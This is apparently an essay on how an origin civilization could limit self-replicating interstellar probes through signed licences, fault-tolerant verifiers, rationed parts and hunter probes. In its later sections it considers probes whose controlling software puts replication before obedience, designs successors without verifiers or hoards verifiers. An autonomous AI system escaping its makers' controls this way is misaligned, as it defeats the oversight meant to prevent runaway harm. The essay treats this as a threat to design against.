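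Suppose Earth wants two copies built at whichever of two stars, ten light-years apart, has more accessible metal. A probe at each star finishes its survey in year 1300 and sends the result to the other star. By 1310 both verifiers have both results. They apply the same rule, so one accepts the licence and the other refuses it. This takes ten years, while sending a question and getting an answer would take 20. The verifiers only have to store ordinary data, and a verifier that doesn't receive the other star's result refuses the licence.

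Related tokens already work over short distances. *Experimental practical quantum tokens with transaction time advantage* (2024) describes a test on optical fibre in the Chinese city of Jinan that used quantum signals but no quantum memory. A transaction took about 15 microseconds, some 12 microseconds less than checking between the two sites would have taken.

Kent assumes that the bank can trust all its agents, which is the weak point for probes. The origin's agents at distant stars are the verifiers, and each probe's parent built that probe's verifier. If one verifier sent the other a false survey result but used the true one itself, both could accept the licence and permit four copies. S-money therefore solves the problem of distance but not dishonest hardware. If the origin can choose the parent and the star in advance, S-money offers little more than an ordinary licence that names them.

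### When construction fails halfway

The hardest case for all these methods is an honest parent that needs a second attempt at a copy. Suppose probe 17 has finished its first copy, 17.1, when a furnace explodes in year 1800 and destroys the half-built 17.2. The verifier's counter started at two and dropped by one before each copy, so it is now at zero. The table shows what happens if the probe presents the same licence again.

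| Method | Result of a second attempt |
|---|---|
| Local record | The verifier finds that serial number 4 is used and refuses |
| Fuses | Both fuses for the licence have burned out, so the verifier refuses |
| Offline cash | A new random string exposes probe 17 as a cheat, although it has made only one copy |
| One-shot keys | Both keys are gone, so the probe cannot sign a new construction order |
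| S-money | The verifier has already announced that the licence is spent |

The verifier could instead subtract from the counter only when a copy is complete, so that a probe licensed to make two copies could try again after an accident. But a power cut between finishing a copy and recording it would then allow a third. A disobedient probe could also stop just short of completion, report a failure and finish the copy where the verifier can't detect it. Counting before construction guarantees at most two copies, so an origin that fears runaway replication should do that and accept that some licences will produce fewer copies than they allow.

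Probe 17 therefore has to request a replacement licence, which takes another 34 years if Earth again needs ten years to decide. From 12 light-years away, Earth can't tell whether the furnace really exploded. If Earth grants one replacement and the probe's report is false, licence 4 leads to three copies instead of two.

Earth can make such a lie less useful by licensing the replacement as a new 17.2 instead of a 17.3. The hidden copy and its replacement would then have the same number and assigned star, Beta Hydri. If the hidden copy went anywhere else, its verifier would reject every later licence. If both went there, they could compare records within a day or so, and only one could use the next licence. The verifier at Tau Ceti should also confirm that the probe has dismantled the remains of the first attempt before it permits another.

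If the furnace is damaged beyond repair in an explosion before probe 17 has started its second copy, Earth might want to give the unused permission to probe 18. With an ordinary licence, Earth has to trust probe 17's verifier to cancel the unused permission. *Revocable Quantum Digital Signatures* (2023) describes quantum signing keys that the holder can destroy in a way that produces a certificate of deletion. The certificate is ordinary data, so probe 17 could send it to Earth by radio. Earth could then license probe 18 without risking an extra copy, provided that probe 17 had kept its quantum key intact until the accident.

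## Keeping a damaged verifier from approving replication

Every method for preventing reuse depends on a working verifier. By the time probe 17 reaches Tau Ceti, its verifier will have spent 1,200 years in space, and some of its circuits will probably have failed. If a fault made it reject genuine licences, the expedition would lose one colony. A false acceptance, in which the verifier approves replication without a valid licence, could start runaway replication even if nobody had stolen or forged a licence.

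### How radiation and age damage circuits

Cosmic rays are fast-moving atomic nuclei, mostly protons, from beyond the solar system. One that passes through a chip leaves a trail of loose electric charge. If enough charge collects in a memory cell, a stored 0 turns into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It doesn't permanently damage the cell, and the computer can rewrite the stored value.

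Measured upset rates vary enormously. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) cites three years of records from ordinary memory chips on JASON-2, a satellite in low Earth orbit. The chips had about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per bit per day, or about 150 a day in 40 megabytes. Hansen, Hillman and colleagues (2018) found far lower rates in the computers on Gaia, a space telescope about 1.5 million km from Earth. They had calculated 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ upsets per bit per day for the processors and 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the main memory, and they measured about half those rates. The last column of the table applies these rates to a 256-bit public key that the probe never repairs.

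| Hardware | Upsets per bit per day | Expected upsets in the key during a 1,200-year flight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory on JASON-2 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 53 |
| Processors on Gaia | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 |
| Main memory on Gaia | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.002 |

Upsets in Gaia's processors rose and fell with cosmic rays from outside the solar system, but not with bursts of protons from the Sun. A probe's upset rate would therefore not fall as it left the Sun behind. The rate would probably be higher between stars than Gaia's, because the solar wind keeps some cosmic rays out of the solar system.

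Radiation causes permanent damage too, by gradually trapping charge in a chip's insulating layers. Austin, Major and colleagues (2025) explain in *Single-event upset simulation and detection in configuration memory* that the smaller transistors in modern chips resist this damage better but are more prone to upsets. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a dose of about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year for a well-shielded chip in low Earth orbit. At that rate probe 17 would absorb 180,000 rad on its way to Tau Ceti, 240 times as much as a satellite absorbs in five years. The true dose would be different, because Earth's magnetic field traps many of the particles that strike satellites.

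Even without radiation, metal whiskers can damage a verifier by connecting two circuits that should be separate. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) mentions these thin filaments, which grow in many conditions for poorly understood reasons.

### Faults that refuse and faults that approve

| Fault | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| A bit flips in the stored public key | Refuses every genuine licence |
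| A bit flips in a received licence | Refuses it until another copy arrives |
| A bit flips in the blueprint | Refuses to build until the probe repairs the blueprint |
| A bit flips in the stored result of the check | Approves a licence that failed the check |
| The program skips the signature check | Approves an unsigned licence |
| A bit flips in the copy counter | Permits 130 copies instead of two |
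| Damage alters the program or jams a circuit | May approve everything |

When data covered by a signature or hash is damaged, the cryptographic check almost always fails and the verifier refuses replication. The dangerous faults occur where the verifier reduces a long calculation to a yes or no, or acts on the answer. For example, an eight-bit copy counter stores 2 as 00000010, and flipping the first bit changes it to 10000010, which is 130.

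In 2021 a single flipped bit ended a public log of web certificates called Yeti 2022. Such logs let website owners spot certificates issued without their permission. Each log is a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the root. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes how his monitoring program recalculated the root from the log's 65,569,149 entries and got a result that didn't match the signed root. He tried flipping each bit in the hash of one suspect entry and found that a single flip explained the mismatch. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

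The operator could not repair the log. Changing the entry to match the damaged hash would have required inverting SHA-256, and signing a corrected root would have left two signed roots for the same tree, which monitors treat as evidence of tampering. The operator therefore permanently stopped adding entries. Web users noticed nothing, because browsers already required most certificates to carry receipts from at least two logs. In 2023, another flipped bit forced a second log, Nessie 2024, to close.

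The damage to Yeti made a check reject good data. The same accident could happen at an origin if a bit flipped in the blueprint hash just before the origin signed probe 17's licence. The signature would be valid, but the hash would not match any blueprint, and the probe would have to wait at least 24 years for a replacement. A second computer at the origin should therefore check every licence against the blueprint before anyone transmits it.

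A log called Sabre was involved in the opposite kind of failure, though radiation did not cause it. Feisty Duck reported that Sabre issued receipts with invalid signatures during an outage. Checking the signatures would have caught the error, but some certificate issuers never did, so the bad receipts ended up in certificates that websites were using.

### How rare a false acceptance must be

Barlow estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 4 × 10¹¹ replications. Suppose each resulting probe's verifier should refuse replication once. The chance of a false acceptance each time must be below 1 in 400 billion, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹², for the expected number across the expedition to be less than one. For a 99% chance of no false acceptances, the limit is about 100 times lower. Sending mostly probes that cannot reproduce would raise both limits about 1,000-fold.

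Lucky guesses use up almost none of this budget. With a signature scheme of 128-bit security, a random string has at most about a 3 × 10⁻³⁹ chance of passing the check, so 4 × 10¹¹ guesses would have only about a 10⁻²⁷ chance of success. Hardware faults are a much larger risk. If each verifier stored its decision as a single bit in a processor like Gaia's for one day, the chance of an upset would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, which would lead to about 13,000 false acceptances across the expedition.

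A probe with no valid licence might run the check repeatedly, and each attempt adds to the risk that a transient fault causes an approval. If the probe tried once a day for 1,000 years, it would make about 365,000 attempts, and the chance of a false approval per attempt would have to be below 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ to stay within the budget. If it tried once a second, the limit would be 8 × 10⁻²³.

The verifier should therefore run only when a complete new message arrives, and should then wait, perhaps for a year, before it accepts another. That wait is short compared with the 24 years a reply from Earth takes. A permanent limit on the number of attempts would be riskier for the expedition, because stray signals could use up the attempts. Between attempts, the probe should cut the power to the circuit that starts the constructor, so that an upset there has no effect.

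### Repairing memory before errors build up

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection for satellites, including error-correcting memory, duplicated calculations and sanity checks on the results. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let a computer work out the correct values of damaged ones. The simplest method is to keep three copies of each bit and take the majority value. Error correction works much better with scrubbing, which means regularly reading the memory and correcting errors before more accumulate.

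The next table uses the measured rate for Gaia's main memory, a 1,200-year flight and the 10¹⁵-bit blueprint from the earlier example. It assumes that upsets are independent and that the repair circuits work.

| Copies of each bit | Repairs | Chance of an error in a 256-bit key | Expected errors in the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.2% | 7 billion |
| 3 | None | 1 in 23 million | 170,000 |
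| 3 | Daily | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.4 |
| 5 | Daily | Less than 1 in 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Five copies and a daily repair are enough to deliver a perfect blueprint almost every time. Better codes need less space than five full copies. For example, Gaia's memory uses a Reed-Solomon code, which adds 32 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can correct the failure of any two chips. However, the probe needs power throughout the flight to make the repairs.

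Upsets can also be correlated. Vargas, Ramos and colleagues (2025) exposed a small computer to a proton beam and saw bursts of errors when particles struck the logic that controls the memory. A code that corrects one or two errors in a block may fail when a burst damages many bits at once.

Error-correcting memory can't catch a mistake in a calculation either. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes a test in which Google researchers ran an AI chip in a proton beam. The most common problem was silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error warning, which occurred about once for every 14 to 20 rad. At 150 rad a year, the chip would make roughly eight to ten silent errors annually. A verifier could use a much smaller chip, which particles would hit less often, but even one such error in the wrong place would exceed its error budget.

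### Voting among several verifiers

Each of Gaia's computers runs three processors in parallel. Its hardware compares their outputs and switches off any processor whose output differs from the other two until it can rejoin them. This arrangement and the error-correcting memory together fixed every upset that Hansen and colleagues analysed.

A probe could similarly carry several verifiers. The number that must agree to approve replication affects the chances of both wrongly approving and wrongly refusing it. In this table, each verifier has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly approving and a 1% chance of wrongly refusing, and all faults are independent.

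| Verifiers that must approve | Chance of a false acceptance | Chance of refusing a genuine licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.1% |

If two out of three verifiers must agree, the usual arrangement in spacecraft, the probability of a false approval is slightly above the limit of 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Requiring three out of five brings it well below the limit and also rejects fewer genuine licences.

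These figures no longer hold if the verifiers can fail together. If one wrong approval in a thousand had a cause that affected every verifier, the chance of a false acceptance would be about 10⁻⁹ in every arrangement with more than one verifier, or 400 times the budget. Identical chips from the same factory also age in the same way. As with the holders of the root key, the remedy is to vary the hardware and software and keep the verifiers far apart.

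The voter, which counts the votes, is another shared weakness. Austin and colleagues sent computers, each with four processor cores and a voter, to the International Space Station. One computer had a rare fault that affected several cores at once. The researchers suspected that radiation had struck the voter itself or the memory that defines the chip's circuits.

A probe does not need a voting circuit if its blueprint is encrypted and the key is split among five verifiers using a threshold scheme, in which any three of the five shares recover the key. Each verifier releases its share only after its own check succeeds. No single circuit can then turn a refusal into an approval, because a damaged circuit that combines the shares would almost certainly produce the wrong key.

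### Approvals that one fault cannot produce

A verifier can also store its decision as a 128-bit pattern instead of one bit. One pattern would mean "approve", and every other pattern would mean "refuse". If the usual refusal pattern differed from the approval pattern in two places, both bits would have to flip on the same day to turn a refusal into an approval. At the rate for Gaia's processors, the chance of that is about 10⁻¹⁵, well within the budget. If all 128 places differed, the chance would be negligible.

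Some chips offer a further advantage because upsets flip their bits mostly in one direction. *Commissioning and Performance of the LHCb Upstream Tracker* (2026) describes a particle detector at CERN whose control software reread certain settings every 30 seconds. Over three months, a stored 1 was about 8,000 times more likely to become a 0 than a 0 was to become a 1. In a chip like that, the approval pattern should consist of 1s and the refusal pattern of 0s. Other chips may behave differently, so the designers would have to test their own.

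A long pattern doesn't help if a fault makes the program jump straight to the instruction that writes it. Each step of the check can instead supply part of the pattern, so that skipping a step leaves it incomplete. The signal that starts the constructor should also be a rapidly changing code rather than a steady voltage, because a short circuit caused by a whisker could easily produce a steady voltage but is very unlikely to produce the code.

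Verifiers also need a safe way to recover. *Control and read-out of the HEPD-02 tracking system onboard CSES-02 satellite* (2025) describes an instrument that continuously repairs the memory defining its circuits. Even after a repair, its control logic can stay stuck in an invalid state, so another computer watches for this and resets the logic. A probe's verifier should refuse replication in any state it doesn't recognize, and by default after every reset.

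Repeating the whole check and requiring every result to be positive reduces the risk from transient faults. If such faults have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a wrong approval in each check, and the errors are independent, the chance of two wrong approvals in a row is one in a trillion. A stuck circuit would give the same wrong answer each time, so the second check should run on different hardware.

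If the licence contains the key that decrypts the probe's blueprint, one flipped bit in a damaged verifier can't approve replication, because the verifier would have to produce the correct 256-bit key by accident. The key doesn't have to be secret to protect against natural damage, as long as the probe doesn't have it before the licence arrives. This protection weakens once the key is on board, because construction takes centuries and a fault could start an extra copy while the blueprint is readable. The probe should therefore erase the key and the readable blueprint after each copy, and the licence should supply a different key for each one.

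### Faults that pass to descendants

A false acceptance, like the reuse of a single licence, does limited harm if the fault stays in one machine, because the extra copies have working verifiers. The origin could tolerate thousands of such accidents. But if the fault is in the blueprint's description of the verifier, one accident could be enough to cause a runaway.

An altered blueprint must pass the parent's hash check before it can reach a copy. Suppose one stored blueprint in a thousand has an error when construction begins, one error in a million disables the verifier but leaves the rest of the probe working, and the hash check wrongly passes one altered blueprint in a billion. The chance that a copy inherits a disabled verifier is then 10⁻¹⁸ per replication, or about one in 2.5 million for the whole expedition.

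The constructor can also build a bad verifier from a perfect blueprint. Wiley expects an intelligent probe to recognize when one of its offspring is seriously abnormal. The parent could test the finished copy's verifier by giving it invalid licences while the copy's constructor is disconnected, and scrap the verifier if it approves any of them.

A few tests would find a jammed circuit but not a rare fault. To be 95% confident that the rate of false acceptance is below 2.5 × 10⁻¹², the parent would need about 1.2 trillion tests without a failure. At 1,000 tests a second, that takes 38 years, which is acceptable when construction takes 1,000 years. The tests cannot show how the verifier will age on its journey, so the copy should repeat them when it arrives.

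### Whether copying gets worse with each generation

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that self-replicating probes would eventually lose the ability to copy themselves, because imprecise machines make each generation slightly worse than the last, even if the blueprint contains no errors. In his simplified model, each generation works 95% as well as its parent, and a probe whose quality falls below 10% cannot copy itself. Since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1, the line fails after 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years.

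This limit depends heavily on Kowald's illustrative numbers. With Barlow's hops of 100 light-years, the same 45 generations would cover 4,500 light-years. If each generation lost 0.23% of its quality instead of 5%, the line would last 1,000 generations, which is about what Barlow needs for the whole galaxy.

Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the decline. In living cells, the machinery that makes proteins is accurate enough for its errors to settle at a stable level. But he argues that nobody would build a probe that accurate, since less accurate probes would be quicker to build and their makers would want results within their own lifetimes. That is a reasonable prediction for a civilization interested only in nearby stars, but it fits poorly with one prepared to guard signing keys for thousands of years.

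The decline in copy quality would limit runaway growth only if the verifier failed before the constructor and refused all approvals once it failed. Suppose verifiers began approving everything when quality fell below one half. In Kowald's model, quality falls below that level in generation 14, and the probes can still copy themselves for about 30 more generations. At two copies each, a single probe would have about a billion descendants in the last of those generations. The designers should therefore make approval depend on the most delicate parts of the probe, so that a deteriorating lineage loses permission to replicate before it loses the ability.

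Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replied that error-correcting codes would prevent the decline and that precise measurement and calibration would keep manufacturing accurate. Kowald's argument doesn't involve errors in the stored data, so the codes don't answer it. Calibration is a stronger reply, because a probe can measure its tools against natural standards that are the same in every generation, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom. A copy can also be more accurate than the tools that made it. For example, machinists have long made flat plates by grinding three rough ones against each other in alternating pairs.

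Wiley compares probes with human cells. If 40% of people develop cancer and a lifetime involves 10¹⁶ cell divisions, the risk is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per division. The budget for probes is about 60,000 times looser, so they could be much less reliable than cells and still meet it. But the comparison is based only on the total number of copies, not on the number of successive generations. Ordinary human cells divide about 50 times before they stop, while Barlow's expedition needs about 1,000 generations.

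Line length matters because cancer usually takes several mutations in the same line of cells. If a runaway also needed four separate faults, each equally likely in any generation, a line 20 times as long would be about 20⁴, or 160,000, times as likely to accumulate all four. That would cancel out Wiley's factor of 100,000. Some stem cells divide far more than 50 times, which weakens the objection. The blueprint hash largely removes it, because damage in the stored design cannot build up unnoticed.

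Wiley also pointed to computer memory, which recharges every bit thousands of times a second with almost no uncorrected errors. This is good evidence that a probe can preserve its blueprint, but weaker evidence about the verifier's logic, because most of the silent errors in Google's chip came from its logic.

Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, makes the most detailed case for error correction. He argues that codes can make copying errors as rare as the designers like, and suggests stronger codes for critical instructions such as the number of offspring. The calculation for five copies of the blueprint supports this for storage errors. He also thinks the blueprint must survive only 23 generations, the number needed to produce a probe for every star. But crossing 100,000 light-years in 23 generations would take hops of more than 4,000 light-years.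 For shorter hops, Barlow's figure of 1,000 generations is more realistic.

In his earlier paper on limiting replication, Ellery was more cautious about counters. He proposed that the probe carry a physical tail of blank memory cells and remove one before each round of copying, since a missing cell is harder to restore by accident than a number in memory. But allowing two offspring per round requires a second counter, and he acknowledged that a fault there could cause uncontrolled replication. A verifier that counts licensed copies has the same weakness. Giving each permitted copy its own fuse or decryption key would avoid it, because a single flipped bit could not then raise the limit from two copies to 130.

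Ellery also recommended storing the instructions in magnetic core memory, which the Apollo guidance computer used. Each bit is the direction of magnetization in a small ring, which radiation is much less likely to change than the charge in a modern chip. Some satellites use a modern form of magnetic memory for the same reason. *The On-Board Computer of the AcubeSAT Mission* (2025), for example, describes a small satellite that keeps its critical settings in two megabytes of it. For instructions that never change, Ellery suggested core rope, in which a wire passes through a ring to store a 1 and around it to store a 0, an arrangement that a cosmic ray cannot alter.

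Core rope's drawback is its size. By Ellery's figures, it holds about 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so a blueprint of 10¹⁵ bits would fill a cube about 740 metres on each side. A verifier program of a million bits would need only 0.4 cubic metres, and the root public key about a tenth of a litre. Nobody could use radio to update a program made of woven wire, so core rope would suit the permanent signature checks that later updates must never remove.

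## Why signatures cannot stop a probe built without a verifier

A probe without a verifier never checks a licence, so the strength of the signature makes no difference to what it builds. Designers could make the verifier almost perfectly reliable and still lose control of probes that lack one.

### The gap between unforgeability and control

Unforgeability means that nobody without the secret key has a realistic chance of producing a valid licence. To guarantee that nobody ever builds a copy without a licence, the origin must also assume that every machine able to build copies contains a working verifier and obeys it.

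Cryptography can't ensure that every probe checks for a licence before copying itself. A probe built without a verifier can copy itself without forging a signature, so unlicensed probes could fill the galaxy even if the signature scheme were unforgeable.

It is harder to ensure that every probe has a verifier than to ensure the same for most locked devices. Someone who buys one of Petrie's AI chips can't make an unlocked one without a chip factory. A probe carries its own factory, and if its constructor can follow a description of a probe with a verifier, it can generally follow one that leaves the verifier out.

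Von Neumann wanted self-copying machines to tolerate changes to their descriptions. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) explains that copying, which even crystals can do, interested him less than how complex a machine must be before it can evolve.

A probe's makers want a machine that copies itself but cannot evolve. Freitas and Merkle argue that such a machine should be less capable than von Neumann's and lack universal construction, the ability to build anything from a description. They also suggest storing a plan of the finished machine instead of the steps for building it, because a small change to an early step can alter the whole result. They cite Drexler's view that replicators built like ordinary machinery are brittle, so making one that could evolve would be a separate and difficult project.

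Instead of being universal, a constructor could in principle be limited to building itself and little else, but this restriction alone would not protect the licence check. A probe without a verifier needs only parts that a licensed probe also has, so even a very limited constructor might be able to build one.

### How a probe without a verifier could arise

An unlicensed line of probes could begin with an accident, with a decision by whoever or whatever controls a probe, or with an outsider who has the blueprint.

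| Origin of the unlicensed line | Likelihood | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Damage removes the verifier from the blueprint | Very low if the hash check works | Error correction, encryption and a brittle design |
| A probe's controller chooses to leave the verifier out | Unknown, and similar for all probes with the same software | Making the probe depend on something it cannot produce |
| An outsider builds probes from the blueprint | Rises with the number of people who have the blueprint and a suitable factory | Secrecy, monitoring and action by other probes |

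Designers can estimate the risk of accidents from the failure rates of parts, as in the earlier estimate of a one-in-2.5-million chance that any copy in the expedition would inherit a disabled verifier.

A deliberate choice doesn't follow such statistics. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the controlling software has a flaw that makes it put replication before obedience in some common situation. Then there is a 1% chance that millions of probes will disobey. Adding verifiers wouldn't help, because the same software directs the construction of all of them.

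Wiley thought that intelligence would make probes safer. He argued that if a runaway is hard to imagine among brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, people should not expect one among equally capable probes. This is a fair reply to the fear of mindless mutation, but it is less reassuring about disobedience. Human colonies founded by people of sound mind have often rejected the authority of distant governments. Greater intelligence would help a probe not only detect accidental damage but also design a successor without a verifier.

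Wiley also set aside the possibility that a malevolent civilization would release a runaway on purpose, because neither side in the debate between Tipler and Sagan was considering that. An origin that uses signatures must consider it, since resisting adversaries is one of the main reasons to use them.

The outsider might even live on the origin's own planet. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) doubts that a galaxy-wide ban on self-replicating probes could hold, because civilizations are not unified. Once the technology is advanced enough, a few individuals could build an illegal fleet. Jacobstein similarly argues that a 99.99% effective ban on nanotechnology could leave its development to the 0.01% who ignore it. Because the probes copy themselves, a single violation may be enough to defeat a ban.

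The outsider doesn't need the skill to design a probe. Freitas and Merkle quote the journalist Clive Thompson, who says that skilled programmers often publish the code for computer viruses without releasing them, and less skilled people then spread them. A probe's blueprint would similarly save an outsider most of the work, but they would still need a factory able to build from it.

### Encrypting the blueprint and spreading out the check

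The Foresight Guidelines recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any damage scrambles it. This protects well against accidents but does little against a controller that has the decryption key, because the controller can keep the readable version once it has decrypted the blueprint. The origin would have to trust the probe to erase that version after each copy, and encryption was meant to make such trust unnecessary.

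Giving each probe a different key doesn't solve this, because all the encrypted blueprints describe much the same machine. Barlow's plan to send mostly probes that can't reproduce would still involve about 400 million full replications. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking a readable blueprint, the expected number of leaks would be about 400. Revocation could not undo a leak.

Designers could also spread the check through the whole probe. The Foresight design rules suggest routing control signals throughout a device so that its subassemblies cannot work independently. Damage to the verifier would then usually stop replication.

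The benefit depends on whether the threat is accidental or deliberate. Suppose an unlicensed probe would work only if ten parts changed in the right way at once, and each change had a one-in-a-million chance of happening by accident. If the changes were independent, the chance of all ten would be 10⁻⁶⁰. But an engineer could make all ten deliberately, which might take about ten times as much work as making one, or somewhat more if the parts interact.

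Even thousands of checks may therefore only delay a capable designer. If each of 10,000 checks took a week to understand and replace, replacing them all would take about 190 years. A delay that long would deter most human thieves, but a probe in Barlow's expedition spends 1,000 years building at each star.

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, raise the possibility of designing replicators so that every mutation makes them fail. They cite experiments with Avida, a program in which pieces of software copy themselves and compete. Some of that software could replicate but not evolve, which is good evidence that something can copy itself without being able to evolve. However, the experiments tested random mutations, so they provide little evidence about a probe that deliberately redesigns itself.

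### Rationing what the probe needs

A more promising approach is to make every copy require something the probe can't obtain without permission. The restriction would apply even to a copy without a verifier.

Ellery and Eiben designed two such controls for self-replicating machines on the Moon. Each is a supply of materials that could be cut off to stop replication. Earth would supply salt, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without it, the machines could not make certain magnets, silicone plastics and oils, or run their metal-refining process. A depot at the lunar south pole would supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material. Without these, the machines could not make motors, tool steel or some of their electronics.

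The controls suit the Moon because the shortages there are real and Earth is only a few days away, though the depots would become bottlenecks as the number of machines grew. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt would not work on Mars, and Ellery later acknowledged that the resource controls would not apply to interstellar probes. An interstellar probe has to be able to build copies from whatever it finds in an unfamiliar planetary system, and its origin can't control access to cobalt or other materials there.

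The origin could instead ration an artificial part that a replicator needs but cannot make, which nanotechnology researchers call a vitamin. The best part to ration would probably be the verifier itself, provided it also did something the constructor needed. The origin would make all the verifiers and send them out sealed. An unlicensed copy without a verifier would then not work, and the supply of verifiers would limit the total number of copies.

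Sending the verifiers separately would be as slow as sending sealed signing modules. The first probes could instead carry the whole supply, and each parent would use some of its verifiers and divide the rest among its offspring. If each of 400 million full replications needed a one-gram verifier, the supply would weigh 400 tonnes, or 4 to 40 tonnes for each of Barlow's 10 to 100 first probes.

Carrying a stock of verifiers on board would create its own problems. Losing one ship early in the expedition could end replication across a large region. The last verifiers would have to survive for about 10 million years before being used. A disobedient probe could also hoard the verifiers meant for its descendants, although each would still require a licence.

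The main weakness of rationing is that it assumes a probe cannot make the part or find a substitute. A universal constructor could make the part once its controller had a description of it. Ordinary engineering ingenuity might be enough to replace the part's function. Rationing therefore works only while the probe's manufacturing ability and inventiveness stay below a level that its makers would have to judge before launch.

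### Refusal by other probes

Signatures are still useful when an unlicensed probe needs help from licensed ones. A colony of licensed probes could require a valid licence from each new arrival before sharing fuel, spare parts or survey data. The colony does the checking, so the newcomer doesn't need a trustworthy verifier. An unlicensed probe couldn't forge a licence, but it might present a copy of a genuine one, so the colony would also have to detect copies.

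But refusal would barely slow a probe that can build its copies entirely from local material. Withholding maps and survey results might make it choose poorer stars, but would not stop it from copying itself.

Designing probes that cannot replicate alone could make refusal more effective. For example, each planetary system might have several machines, none of which could make every part of a copy. A machine that tried to replicate without a licence would then fail as long as the others refused to supply the missing parts. This would work well against a fault in a single machine, but not if all the machines had the same flawed software, or if one of them learned to make the missing parts. Dividing the work between stars would be safer but much slower, because every copy would have to wait for parts from another star.

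### Whether hunters could catch a runaway

The origin could also send machines to disable unlicensed probes. Jacobstein recommends considering an "immune system" against dangerous replicators that built-in controls fail to stop. He acknowledges that skilled attackers might turn such a system against itself, as in an autoimmune disease.

Most research on probes that hunt other probes is meant to explain why nobody has seen a self-replicating probe. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some of these probes might mutate into predators and eat the others. Later researchers tested whether predators could keep the numbers low enough to explain the lack of sightings. Their models also give some idea of whether an origin could suppress a runaway.

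Distance is the first obstacle to hunting down such a probe. Wiley argues that probes can realistically meet only at stars, since chasing a small machine through interstellar space would be extremely difficult. If hunters and runaways travel and replicate at the same speed, hunters that start behind can never catch the expanding frontier. Hunters that advance 10% faster need 10,000 years to make up a 1,000-year head start, and they must pursue the runaways in every direction.

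Suppose two unlicensed copies leave for stars 100 light-years away, and a licensed colony 500 light-years from their starting point can send hunters at 10% of the speed of light. Even if someone reports the launch immediately and knows where the copies are going, the news takes 500 years to reach the colony, and the hunters may need another 6,000 years to reach the targets. At Barlow's speed, 1% of the speed of light, the copies arrive in year 10,000, after the hunters. If the copies also travel at 10% of the speed of light and take 1,000 years to build two offspring each, 16 great-grandchildren are already on the way to other stars by year 6,500.

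Getting ahead of the runaway would be easier than chasing it. A radio warning always travels faster than the probes, so licensed colonies in its path could prepare. Wiley found that predators can create a "shadow", a region beyond them that the other probes never reach, and that enough groups of predators could surround a civilization's probes. He considered this unlikely because the predators would arise from random mutations. An origin could place defenders deliberately, which makes containment more plausible, but they would have to be in position before the runaway arrived.

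Hunters would have more time to catch probes behind the frontier. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) agree that predators would struggle to catch probes moving outward, but point out that probes remaining in explored regions would be exposed. Hunters might therefore clear old territory while the frontier kept expanding. Nicholson and Forgan's exploration simulation lets every probe know instantly where all the others are going, which they call unrealistic. Real hunters would have to work from information often centuries out of date.

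### What the predator–prey models predict

Forgan modelled predators and prey on a network of 500 stars with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. If R is the number of prey probes at a star and P the number of predators, both in thousands, and travel between stars is left out, the equations are:

change in R = 0.6R × (1 − R/20) − 1.333RP

change in P = RP − P

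Both equations give changes per million years. In the first, prey multiply towards a limit of 20,000 per star, while predators reduce their number by eating them. In the second, predators multiply by eating prey and die at a constant rate.

The predators' numbers are steady when R = 1, which happens at 1,000 prey per star. With fewer prey, predators die faster than they reproduce, and the prey recover. At equilibrium, the equations give about 430 predators per star. Predation has cut the prey to 5% of their limit, but 500 stars would still have about half a million. Forgan's full simulations also allow travel between stars, and large numbers of prey survived in all of them. The populations became steady in some runs and kept oscillating in others.

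With very little travel between stars, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle. Barlow's probes would explore the whole galaxy in about 10 million years, so predators in that version of the model would act far too slowly to prevent a runaway. The model assumes that raw materials never run out and that the stars don't move relative to one another. It also leaves out coordination among the predators.

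Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that predators would not starve without prey. A mutated probe could presumably still mine asteroids, so they added a term for predators that build copies from raw materials. In their main example, the prey die out and the predators then grow exponentially at a rate comparable to the original probes'. When predators can replicate only by eating prey, the two populations coexist, either oscillating or settling at steady levels.

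These results leave the origin with a difficult choice, because hunters that depend on their prey leave some alive, while hunters that can live without prey may become the next runaway. Chen and colleagues' model has no stars or travel times, so it shows what could happen in one place but not whether hunters could reach every prey probe. Both models also treat populations as continuous quantities, so a population can recover from a tiny fraction of a probe, when in reality the last probe would have been destroyed.

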